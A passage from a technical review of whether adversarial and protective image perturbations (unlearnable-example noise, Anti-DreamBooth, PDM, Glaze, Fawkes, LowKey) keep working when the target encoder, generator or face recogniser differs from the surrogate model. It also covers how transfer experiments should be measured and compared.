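| MoCo v2+ | 100% | 79.1% | 42.52% | 99.43% |
| SupCon | 100% | 76.2% | 54.49% | 99.27% |
| SwAV | 100% | 56.4% | 3.61% | 93.30% |

The success rate averages 73% over all 32 pairs, so changing the encoder lowers it by 27 points. A perturbation fitted only to one encoder's parameter values would do much worse. The rate varied widely between pairs, with 11 above 90% and five below 50%.

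The NNCLR encoder gave the chosen class for 99.43% of perturbations from MoCo v2+ but only 20.66% of those from SwAV, so differences in how hard the targets are to fool can't explain the spread in rates. Transfer depends on the pair of encoders, as one would expect if some pairs share more features than others. Lei and colleagues say their method disrupts features common to many encoders instead of overfitting to one. That fits most of the pairs, but hardly fits the transfer from SwAV to VIbCReg, where the rate was 3.61%.

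This experiment provides limited evidence about the V1-fitted noise for two reasons. First, its perturbations imitate a chosen image and may contain real features of that image, which any encoder trained on CIFAR-10 might recognise. Second, it changes the pretraining method and the starting weights together, and includes no target model that differs from the surrogate only in its seed.

Changing the pretraining data seems to weaken the perturbations more. Zhou, Hu and colleagues computed AdvEncoder perturbations on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on traffic-sign classifiers built from ImageNet encoders. They conclude that the attack transfers effectively between pretraining datasets, but they don't give an average drop in their discussion. Zhou, Li and colleagues later found that AdvEncoder perturbations were easier to defend against when they came from an encoder pretrained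 on different data rather than the same data.

The two findings are compatible, since an attack can lose some of its strength and still work. But the second finding comes from networks trained to resist perturbations, so the loss might be larger or smaller in networks without that training. The comparison also uses accuracy under attack, which depends partly on each network's accuracy on clean images, and that accuracy changes with the pretraining data.

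### Perturbations chosen to follow a lineage

Some perturbations work on a model and the models derived from it but fail on most others. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) describes how to generate such perturbations and use them to detect stolen models. A model's owner keeps a secret set of perturbed images that the model misclassifies. If a suspect model makes the same mistakes on enough of them, the owner concludes that someone derived it from theirs.

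An ordinary transferable perturbation is useless for this, because it would also incriminate independently trained models. Lukas and colleagues therefore score each perturbed image by

score = (share of derived models that repeat the mistake) × (1 − share of independent models that repeat it)

An image scores 0 if it fools every model or none of them. It scores 1, making it perfectly "conferrable", only if it fools all the derived models and no independent ones. The researchers trained 18 models of each kind, searched for perturbations that scored high on them, and built the fingerprint only from images that scored at least 0.95.

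The perturbations were much less specific on new models. With a maximum change of 0.01 of the pixel range, they worked 85% of the time on five new derived models and 42% of the time on five new independent ones, with an average score of 0.49. With a maximum change of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. So the search had partly overfitted to the 36 models it used, and larger perturbations transferred more often to both derived and independent models.

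A fingerprint can still work well. With a budget of 0.025, derived models repeated the mistakes about 30 percentage points more often than independent ones. Over 100 images, this difference separated ten new derived models from ten independent ones without error.

The new derived models were trained from scratch on labels assigned by the original model, while the independent models were trained on the true labels. Both groups had different weights from the original. The derived models inherited something about how the original classifies images, which is further evidence that a perturbation can be specific to a model's behaviour without being tied to its parameter values. The fingerprint also survived several kinds of fine-tuning, where the derived model starts from the original's weights.

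A derived model may not inherit the original's weaknesses if it starts from different pretrained weights. Lukas and colleagues took a network pretrained on a reduced-size version of ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 images with the original model's labels. The fingerprint failed to identify the resulting network as a derived model. They note that it passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, perhaps too quickly to pick up the original's weaknesses.

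However, the fingerprint survived when the same pretrained network learned from CINIC, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. This may be because the original model had trained on CIFAR-10, so its labels for those pictures were probably almost all correct and contained little information about its peculiarities. On unfamiliar pictures, it would make more mistakes for the new network to copy. If so, whether the fingerprint survives depends on the labels as well as the starting weights.

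Conferrable examples show that some perturbations exploit weaknesses specific to one lineage, but not that most do, because the search optimized for this property and the filter discarded images without it. Even after the search, the perturbations often fooled independent models, partly because many pairs of original and wrong class were similar, such as cat and dog, which makes a shared mistake more likely. Standard attacks such as PGD gave lower scores at small budgets. An earlier fingerprint, which used images close to the original model's decision boundary, had nearly the same success rate on derived models (17.61%) as on independent ones (16.29%).

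To estimate how common lineage-specific perturbations are, an experimenter would have to compute ordinary perturbations on a public encoder, keep all of them, and test each one on two groups of networks. The first group would be fine-tuned versions of that encoder, and the second would be matching fine-tuned versions of another encoder, pretrained on the same data from a different seed. The estimate would be the share of perturbations that worked only on the first group. Repeating the test with a second encoder pretrained on different data would show how much that share grows when the data changes too.

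## Protected photographs and artwork used with a different model

A protective perturbation usually still works on another version of the same image generator, but it often fails on a generator with a different image encoder. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) compared six protections for photographs of faces, all computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All six still worked on version 2.1, but only one had any effect on SDXL, a larger model in the same series.

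These protections are meant to prevent personalisation, in which someone fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of a person and then uses it to generate new pictures of them. As with unlearnable examples for classifiers, the target model trains on the perturbed images, but it may need only four.

### How the perturbations work on a generator

Stable Diffusion has an image encoder, which compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers called the latent, and a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers c. During training, a denoising network receives a latent mixed with random noise ε and makes a prediction ε̂ of that noise. Training lowers the loss

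L = ‖ε̂(z_τ, τ, c) − ε‖²

where z_τ is the noisy latent and τ records how much noise it contains. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, perturb photographs to raise this loss. DreamBooth is the personalisation method they want to defeat. As with EMN, the target doesn't exist yet, so they repeat three steps:

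1. They fine-tune a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs of the person.
2. They adjust the perturbation to raise the copy's loss on the protected photographs.
3. They fine-tune the surrogate itself on the protected photographs.

This kind of protection causes the target model to learn something wrong, whereas EMN leaves it little to learn. Park and colleagues adopt the explanation that fine-tuning trains the generator to cancel the errors the perturbation causes, and that this correction then spoils the pictures it generates.

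If so, the errors should point in the same direction for every photograph, so that the corrections add up. The method of Park and colleagues, PDM, is designed to do this. It takes the prediction error r_p = ε̂ − ε for the protected photograph, and the average error r_t for one fixed target image, and maximises

⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

For example, if r_t points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), an error of (3, 4) scores 5 and an error of (4, −3) scores 0, although both have the same length. Direction made a large difference in the tests. An objective that increased only the length of the errors produced longer errors than PDM's (57.4 compared with 52.1), but it lowered a score for likeness to the person only from 0.406 to 0.346. PDM's objective lowered that score to 0.069.

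Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, protect artwork using only an encoder Φ:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖²

Glaze first redraws an artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's. It then alters the original so that an image encoder gives it features close to those of the redrawn copy, while limiting how visible the change may be. A generator fine-tuned on the protected work should then learn a style closer to Van Gogh's than to the artist's own.

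Both approaches compute the pixel changes through an image encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) identifies the encoder as the vulnerable part of these generators. Attacks that perturbed the latent directly, and so could not exploit the encoder, were much less effective. If the surrogate and target share an encoder, the test is therefore close to white-box for the part that seems to matter most.

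### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL

Park and colleagues protected four photographs of each of ten people, changing each pixel value by at most 12/255, and fine-tuned all three generators on the protected photographs. Their likeness score is the share of generated pictures that contain a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the person. The table shows how much each protection lowered the score compared with unprotected photographs on the same generator.

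| Protection | SD 1.5 (the surrogate) | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 83% | 83% | 30% |
| PhotoGuard | 58% | 58% | −4% |
| ACE | 45% | 31% | −6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 24% | 26% | −5% |
| CAAT | 18% | 20% | −3% |
| AdvDM | 16% | 19% | −5% |

The raw scores would give a different impression because SDXL reproduces faces better than version 1.5, with an unprotected score of 0.662 compared with 0.406. PDM removed almost a third of the likeness on SDXL, but the resulting score of 0.461 is still higher than the unprotected score on version 1.5.

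Version 2.1 has the same image encoder as 1.5 but a different text encoder and denoising network, and its training images come from the same large web collection. SDXL replaces all three parts, so the results are consistent with the encoder being decisive but don't isolate its effect. Measuring how far the perturbations move the latents in SDXL's encoder would help identify the cause of the failure. The new encoder would explain it if the latents hardly moved, while the cause would lie in the rest of the generator if they moved as far as in the older encoder.

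*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that existing protections disturbed a generator much less when its encoder and decoder had been trained differently. This evidence about the encoder is indirect, because the training was meant to make the encoder robust and an ordinary new encoder might not have the same effect.

It isn't clear why PDM's protection partly survived on SDXL. Possible reasons are its stronger objective, the random alterations to the protected picture during training, and its perturbations being slightly more visible than most of the others. A fainter version still beat all the older methods on version 1.5, but the SDXL comparison didn't include it.

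### Transfer within one family of generators

Many favourable results come from generators that share an encoder. Le and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned version 2.1 on the protected photographs. No face was detectable in 62% of the resulting pictures, almost the same as the 63% when they computed the perturbations on version 2.1 itself. Without protection, the figure was 7%.

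They also computed perturbations on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 in turn. On version 2.0, this ensemble raised the share of pictures without a face from 70% to 79%. On version 2.1, it raised the share from 62% to 70%, but this doesn't test transfer because version 2.1 was one of the surrogates.

Later work often tests within the same model family. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that protection weakened little between Stable Diffusion versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. It describes its preliminary results on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, as "not yet conclusive". *Structure Disruption* (2025) calls a test from version 2.0 to version 1.5 "black-box", which is correct for the denoising network but misleading for the encoder, since both versions share it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) don't test unknown models in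 *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*. They assume full access to the target model and describe this as the common assumption.

*VOID* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from similar tests. Its perturbations, computed on version 1.5, also worked on version 2.1, DreamShaper and LCM, and it concludes that they exploit something diffusion models have in common rather than "model-specific surrogate parameters". But DreamShaper is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so shared lineage could explain that result. The tests on two FLUX models are more informative because those models have a different architecture and encoder. Their outputs had severe colour shifts and distortions but didn't collapse into noise as outputs had in the earlier tests, so some of the effect carried over.

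A method can also work on many generators without its perturbations transferring between them. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports good results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, using new perturbations constructed against each model. This is useful to someone about to publish a picture, but it doesn't help protect pictures already online with an older perturbation.

### Different encoders and video generators

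One Glaze experiment used different encoders for the artist and the imitator. The imitator always fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the same encoder, trained on ImageNet. The artist computed the protection on an encoder with a different architecture, trained either on ImageNet or on CelebA, a dataset of faces. With CelebA, the two encoders shared neither architecture nor training data, but artists still judged the protection successful more than 90.2% of the time, compared with about 94% when the encoders matched and under 5% without protection. The success rate was only slightly different when both encoders were trained on ImageNet.

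This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new encoder alone defeated five protections on SDXL. One possible explanation is that Glaze's perturbations imitate a real picture in another style, so they may contain features that many encoders respond to. The measures also differ, since the artists could count the protection as successful if the picture was ugly, even if it still resembled the original style. Park and colleagues didn't test Glaze.

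Results for video generators are much less encouraging. In *IPV-Bench*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) applied five protections to 500 images and used four generators to turn each image into a video. They measured the distance between the videos from protected and unprotected images. Two samples of videos from unprotected images also differ slightly by chance, so they estimated a noise floor for each generator that these chance differences exceed only 5% of the time.

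| Perturbation | Wan | SkyReels | SVD | Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Mist | 8.5 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| I2VGuard | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| VGMShield | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| EditShield | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Random noise | 6.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Only four of the 20 combinations of protection and generator exceed the floor, and about one would be expected to by chance. None of the protections had a measurable effect on Seedance, a commercial service. Random noise did as well as most of the protections, although this comparison is a little unfair. All the perturbations had the same limit of 16/255 per value, but the random noise changed the images about four times as much as I2VGuard did, measured by squared error.

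Overfitting to a single surrogate, the cause proposed by Li, Sheng and colleagues, can't fully explain these failures. I2VGuard was designed for SVD but had no measurable effect on it, while it did work on Wan, which it was never designed for. Its failure on SVD, its own surrogate, is a more basic problem than poor transfer.

### Face cloaks

Face recognisers are a different kind of target. A recogniser's feature extractor Φ turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system compares new faces with stored ones. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced a program that "cloaks" photographs by moving their features towards those of another person:

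minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ))

Here x_T is a photograph of the other person, whom the program chooses for having features very unlike the user's. Visible change is again limited.

In a hypothetical example, a face recogniser describes each photograph with two features. Alice's real photographs lie near (0, 0), but the cloak moves the ones she posts to (10, 10), and a company stores that point under her name. A security camera later takes an uncloaked picture of her with features (0, 1). The nearest stored face is Bea's at (2, 0), so the system identifies her as Bea. In another recogniser, the same cloak might move the posted photographs only to (1, 1). Alice's stored photographs would then be closest to the new picture, so the system would identify her correctly.

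LowKey, released in 2021, alters a photograph to move the features that face recognisers extract from it as far as possible from their original position, in several recognisers at once. It does not move them towards the features of a chosen target person.

Fawkes's developers trained four feature extractors by combining two architectures with two face datasets. Cloaks gave complete protection when the user and the company had the same extractor. In one example where the architectures and data differed, the cloak shifted the features only slightly. The developers then computed cloaks on extractors trained to resist adversarial perturbations. These cloaks worked at least 95% of the time in every pairing, and 100% of the time when the two extractors shared neither architecture nor data. Springer and colleagues similarly found that perturbations transferred better when computed on slightly robust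 surrogate models.

The developers also tested cloaks on three commercial services in 2020, using photographs of one team member. Ordinary cloaks caused errors on 100% of test pictures at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and none at Face++. Cloaks made with a robust extractor caused errors on every test picture at all three. Nobody outside the companies knows what their recognisers had in common with the surrogate.

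### Recognisers that the cloaks did not target

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) found Fawkes much less effective. The researchers used photographs of 530 celebrities and cloaked all the stored pictures of one person at a time. They measured how often the system misidentified that person in uncloaked pictures, and averaged the results over 20 people. The original version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate on only one recogniser, its own surrogate model.

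The later version 1.0 used a new surrogate, a ResNet trained on the MS-Celeb-1M collection. The table compares this version with LowKey on five other recognisers.

| Recogniser | What it shares with the Fawkes 1.0 surrogate | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Type of network and training loss | Worked | Worked |
| FaceNet | Neither type of network nor data | Worked | Worked |
| VGG-Face | Neither type of network nor data | Worked | Worked |
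| MagFace | Type of network and data | Failed | Worked |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | Neither type of network nor data | Failed | Failed |

Shared pretraining data didn't guarantee transfer. Fawkes 1.0 failed on MagFace, which was trained on the same dataset as the surrogate, but worked on three recognisers trained on other datasets. LowKey did work on MagFace, so the failure must come from something more specific to Fawkes 1.0 and MagFace, perhaps the different training loss.

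CLIP's resistance seems to depend on its original pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces removed most of that resistance, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a version that stayed closer to the original weights. LowKey raised that version's error rate only from about 8% to 16%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' results differed from those of the Fawkes experiments partly because the two teams measured protection differently. The Fawkes tests trained a new classification layer on top of the extractor, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues looked for the nearest stored face. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried both methods, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time with a trained layer and 73% to 77% of the time with the nearest face. This gap is too small to explain why the original version of Fawkes failed almost everywhere.

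Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present these results as evidence that cloaks fail on future models, but the dates only partly support this. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the results are better evidence that cloaks fail on unfamiliar models than on future ones.

In another experiment, covering a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations on four ImageNet classifiers available in 2015 and tested them on later ones. Accuracy fell from 76% to 8% on a network from December 2015, from 79% to 38% on one from April 2020, and from 83% to 57% on a vision transformer from October 2020. The perturbations clearly weakened over the years, even though all the models were ImageNet classifiers. But their description, "near-ineffective", is too strong for the 26-point loss on the vision transformer.

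### Why the protector is at a disadvantage

A person who posts a cloaked photograph can't change it once a company has copied it. The company can keep the copy and try every recogniser that appears later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a repeated game in which, each round, the user may improve the cloak and the company may improve its recogniser. Once the company has a recogniser that resists the cloaks used up to some date, it can rely on the photographs from before that date and ignore later ones.

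The protection therefore fails if even one of the models the company tries works. Suppose a cloak has a 90% chance of defeating each new recogniser. If the chances are independent, it defeats all ten of ten recognisers only 35% of the time. Real recognisers share weaknesses, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't exceed 90%.

Improving a cloak doesn't change the photographs a person has already shared. When all of a person's pictures had the Fawkes 1.0 cloak, the Fawkes 1.0 surrogate model misidentified that person every time. When half the pictures had the original cloak instead, the error rate was 6%. Unprotected pictures cause the same problem, and most people already have some online. In the Fawkes experiments, the protection rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's pictures were uncloaked.

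Protection against image generators seems to weaken, but not disappear, when some of the photographs are unprotected. With Anti-DreamBooth, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 29% when two of the four photographs were unprotected. *Location Matters* (2026), which computes perturbations on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, reports a fall from 93% to 69% when half the photographs were unprotected.

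The user also can't see whether the protection worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that someone who posts photographs only because of the cloak ends up with less privacy than before.

### How the developers reply

Fawkes's developers expected cloaks to improve as recognisers did, which would protect new photographs but not old ones. Glaze's developers, some of whom also worked on Fawkes, write that they are "under no illusion" that Glaze will last, and offer it as a first step until laws and regulations catch up. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also want legislation, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether temporary protection is worth having.

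The main technical remedy is to compute the perturbation on an ensemble of models, which makes it less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. LowKey, which does this, transferred more widely than Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say a new cloak could also target CLIP and work on every recogniser they tested, but they expect it to fail on later ones. Park and colleagues suggest training PDM on several generators with different architectures. This would require more computation during training but no more to protect each picture. They haven't tested whether it would help with newer generators.

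Other developers aim only to make misuse harder. *CAT* (2025) describes PhotoGuard's purpose as making it harder to edit a picture with a diffusion model. How much harder depends on which other models are available. If a protection works on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not on SDXL, an imitator only has to download another free model. A face-recognition company that switched models would have to reprocess all its stored photographs, but the new model could defeat the cloaks of thousands of users at once.

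Glaze's developers also argue that generators are harder to make resistant than recognisers. A recogniser outputs only a name, which a weakened cloak may not change, but any remaining shift in style can still show in a generated picture. When they trained a generator to resist Glaze, artists still rated the protection successful at least 88.7% of the time, partly because this training made the generator's pictures worse.

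Temporary protection may also be more useful to an artist than to someone hiding their face. In a survey by Glaze's developers, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their older styles. Faces change much more slowly, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still reliably identify them at 30.

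## A fair test of transfer

The lack of clean baselines can't explain all of the lost protection in the cross-weight test, where noise fitted to one set of ImageNet weights was tested on others. Something about the new networks must have weakened the noise or helped them learn despite it. The test changed too many things at once to identify the cause, and most other experiments on transfer have the same problem.

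### What each experiment changed

Each row of the table compares two or more networks exposed to the same kind of perturbation. "Unclear" means the published description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

| Comparison | Seed | Pretraining recipe | Pretraining data | Architecture | Frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1-fitted noise: V1 weights and "V2" or "V3" weights | Changed | Unclear | Probably the same | Unclear | Probably the same |
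| V1-fitted noise: V1 weights and CIFAR-100 weights | Changed | Unclear | Changed | Unclear | Probably the same |
| Older noise: random weights and frozen pretrained weights | Changed | Pretraining added | Pretraining added | Same | Changed |
| BAIT noise: ImageNet weights and CIFAR-100 or SVHN weights | Changed | Unclear | Changed | Probably the same | None |
| Adversarial perturbations: ten ResNet-18s trained from scratch | Changed | No pretraining | No pretraining | Same | None |
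| TDAA: encoders pretrained with different methods | Changed | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Downstream Transfer Attack: full fine-tuning and LoRA | Same | Same | Same | Small modules added | Changed |
| Protected photographs: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | Changed | Unclear | Unclear | Changed | Unclear |

Only the ten ResNet-18s differed from one another in a single respect, and they were tested on adversarial perturbations after training, not trained on images with added noise. Every comparison of pretraining data also includes the effect of a new seed, so a drop in transfer can be attributed to the data only if it is larger than the drop from a new seed alone.

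Wang and colleagues compared random starting weights with frozen pretrained weights, so they changed pretraining and freezing together. Li and colleagues also tested freezing on its own.

Researchers can also mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore includes tests between robust and non-robust networks of the same architecture. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a good example of such an effect in TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks and 25 ImageNet classifiers. Three of its vision transformers share an architecture but were trained differently. With one attack designed for transformers, perturbations from these three surrogates cut the average accuracy of other networks to 35.93%, 24.70% and 18.61%.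 With a strong general-purpose attack, the three figures were only 4 points apart, so the effect of training also depends on the attack.

### Raw and conditional success

Researchers use at least two success rates for adversarial perturbations, and the two can rank attacks differently.

raw success = share of all perturbed images that the target misclassifies

conditional success = share of the perturbations that fool the surrogate and also fool the target

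Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report raw success rates for more than a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed most of the perturbations on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives their results in per cent for the fast gradient sign method and its ten-step version.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
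|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |

The ten-step attack succeeds twice as often as the one-step attack on the surrogate but less often on every target. Of the ten-step images that fool the surrogate, at most 37% also fool VGG-16. For the one-step attack, that share could be anywhere from 8% to 100%, because we can't tell from the averages whether the two networks failed on the same images.

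The last column shows a weakness of raw success. Both attacks reach about 40% on the adversarially trained network, presumably because it misclassifies many of these images without any perturbation. Katzir and Elovici exclude such errors by requiring the perturbation to change the answers of both surrogate and target. Li, Guo and colleagues use only images that all the networks in their main comparison classify correctly, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* does much the same. This makes the targets comparable, but images that every network classifies correctly are probably easier than average, and attacks may be less likely to succeed on them.

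An average that includes the surrogate can hide a failure to transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues report averages of 30.3% for the one-step attack and 27.7% for the ten-step attack over all 13 models and defences. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so the gap grows from 2.6 to 7 points.

Someone protecting a portrait cares about the raw success rate minus the errors the target would make anyway. Conditional success is more useful for judging whether a perturbation is specific to its surrogate, but it also depends on how far the attack pushed each image past the surrogate's decision boundary.

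### Retained protection

Neither success rate suits unlearnable examples. For them, the measure is retained protection, which as a formula is

R = (A_clean − A_noise) / (A_clean − A_chance)

where A_clean is the clean baseline, A_noise is the clean test accuracy after training on protected images, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. A value of 1 means that the target does no better than chance, and 0 means that the noise had no effect.

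For BAIT noise and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, the figures of Li and colleagues give

CIFAR-10: (84.10 − 14.40) / (84.10 − 10) = 69.70 / 74.10 = 0.94

CIFAR-100: (55.73 − 20.77) / (55.73 − 1) = 34.96 / 54.73 = 0.64

The two accuracies, 14.40% and 20.77%, are not directly comparable because chance depends on the number of classes. The first is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, while the second is about 20 times the 1% expected with a hundred.

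For EMN noise on CIFAR-10, the two 2026 studies of pretrained targets give almost the same value:

all layers trainable (Li and colleagues): (84.10 − 61.82) / (84.10 − 10) = 0.30

blocks 1 and 2 frozen (Wang and colleagues): (90.54 − 64.93) / (90.54 − 10) = 0.32

Freezing does make a difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, retained protection was 0.62 with only block 4 frozen and 0.32 with blocks 1 and 2 frozen. The two studies used different training recipes, which probably offset the effect of freezing.

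Retained protection on one dataset is a poor guide to retained protection on another. The table shows results for four kinds of noise that Li and colleagues tested, all on the same ImageNet-pretrained network with every layer trainable.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| GUE | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| LSP | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| BAIT | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

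GUE protects CIFAR-10 fairly well but does almost nothing for CIFAR-100, so a transfer test on only one dataset could make it look robust or useless, depending on which one was used.

The SVHN column assumes that chance is 10%. If the baseline were instead the score for always answering "1", BAIT's retained protection would be about 1.08. Retained protection can exceed 1 when a model does worse than the baseline, so a study needs to specify which baseline it uses.

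### The missing clean baselines

Neither study gives clean baselines in its main comparison of pretraining datasets. Without them, results cannot be compared reliably between rows, because a network pretrained on house numbers may be worse at recognising cats even when it trains on clean photographs. Methods within a row can still be ranked, because they are all tested on the same target and so have the same baseline.

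The clean-training baseline from one study can't be used to calculate retained protection in the other. Wang and colleagues report 64.27% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 trained on EMN noise, while Li and colleagues report 55.73% for the same kind of network trained on clean images. Combining these results would give a retained protection of −0.16, wrongly implying that the noise improved accuracy.

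The published figures do give some limits, though. Noise hardly ever raises accuracy, so the clean baseline should be at least as high as the best accuracy under any noise in the same row, and it can't exceed 100%. Retained protection rises with the baseline, so these two limits give a range. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 weights, for example, TUE noise allowed 82.26% accuracy and BAIT noise 20.58%. BAIT's retained protection is then between

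(82.26 − 20.58) / (82.26 − 10) = 0.85 and (100 − 20.58) / (100 − 10) = 0.88

The table applies the same method to other results from Li and colleagues. The last column gives the exact value for ImageNet weights, where the baseline is known.

| Noise | Protected data | Target's weights | Accuracy | Retained protection | With ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20.58 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.94 |
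| BAIT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 22.89 | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.64 |
| BAIT | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.21 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.64 |
| EMN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 28.33 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.30 |
| TUE | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.00 | 0.00 to 0.57 | 0.02 |

BAIT loses some protection on CIFAR-10 when the target has CIFAR-100 weights. On CIFAR-100, its retained protection is slightly higher with CIFAR-10 weights than with ImageNet weights, even though accuracy is also about 2 points higher. EMN protects CIFAR-10 better when the target has SVHN weights. TUE may not, since 49% could be the highest accuracy this target can reach on clean images.

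A different clean baseline can't account for all the protection the V1-fitted noise lost on the other weights. Its retained protection was 0.77 on matching weights, if the usual clean baseline of 90.54% applies. On the other weights, accuracy was at least 45%, so even a clean baseline of 100% would give at most (100 − 45) / (100 − 10) = 0.61. The baseline could still change the size of the loss, since a baseline of 80% would give at most 0.50.

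### What low accuracy can hide

A network can score close to chance and still have learned a good deal from protected images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s from scratch on protected CIFAR-10 images and saved the weights after every epoch. They then froze each saved network's features and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. As a control, they did the same with a network with random features.

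| Features learned from | Best accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97 |
| EMN noise | 39.56 |
| REM noise | 41.02 |
| LSP noise | 43.31 |
| NTGA noise | 57.12 |
| AR noise | 58.73 |
| Error-maximising noise | 69.99 |

The 39.56% result is less than 4 percentage points better than the control, which used random features. Without that control, the result would look like clear evidence that EMN noise had failed. The small gain over the control may be partly luck, because 39.56% is the best result from many saved networks, while the control had only one.

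Error-maximising noise drove ordinary test accuracy below chance, but the network's features still gave 70% accuracy after the final layer was trained with clean labels. This noise contains features that real classifiers use, so the network had learned useful features but attached them to the wrong classes.

A pretrained target needs a different control. This control is the pretrained network before it has trained on any protected images, with a new final layer fitted to the same 5,000 clean images. If it already reached 70%, a similar result after training on protected images would not show that the network had learned anything from them.

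When a trainer has both clean and protected images, the best comparison is with training on the clean ones alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 95.12% accuracy with a fully clean training set, 69.68% after replacing half of it with protected images, and 91.16% with the clean half alone. Having fewer clean images therefore explains only about 4 points of the drop, and adding the protected images caused the other 21. By contrast, adding BAIT's protected images to clean ones left accuracy about the same or raised it slightly.

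*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) proposes going beyond test accuracy by measuring how well a model's parameters can still learn and how unlearnable a dataset is. These measures could help explain a failure, but a protector would still need to know how accurate the trainer's model can become.

The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of a network that the experimenter tests) also affects the measured accuracy. With AR noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that test accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* reports that test accuracy fell sharply after the third epoch, as training accuracy rose sharply. A trainer with a few clean images could notice the fall and keep the earlier network. The two 2026 studies don't specify in their experimental settings whether the accuracies come from the final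 checkpoint or the best one. Reporting both accuracies would be useful, provided the experimenter picks the best checkpoint using validation images separate from the test set.

A determined trainer might also try to remove the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this with orthogonal projection. They train a linear classifier on the protected images, so that its weights pick up the pattern for each class, and then remove from every image the part that lies along those weights:

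X_recovered = X − QQᵀX

Each column of X is an image, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the classifier's weights. With ten classes, removing these directions takes away at most ten of an image's 3,072 dimensions, so most of the real content survives. The paper concludes that noise with one linearly separable pattern per class doesn't stop models from learning the data.

### Learning rates and rival methods

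The target's learning rate can affect how much of the noise it learns. Li and colleagues used 0.001 for pretrained targets. Wang and colleagues describe their optimiser and a "standard learning rate schedule" but don't give the rate. A low rate probably keeps the network closer to its pretrained features, which should help it use the real content, while a higher rate makes it easier for the network to learn the noise. The low rate may also be why Li and colleagues' clean baseline is only 84.10%.

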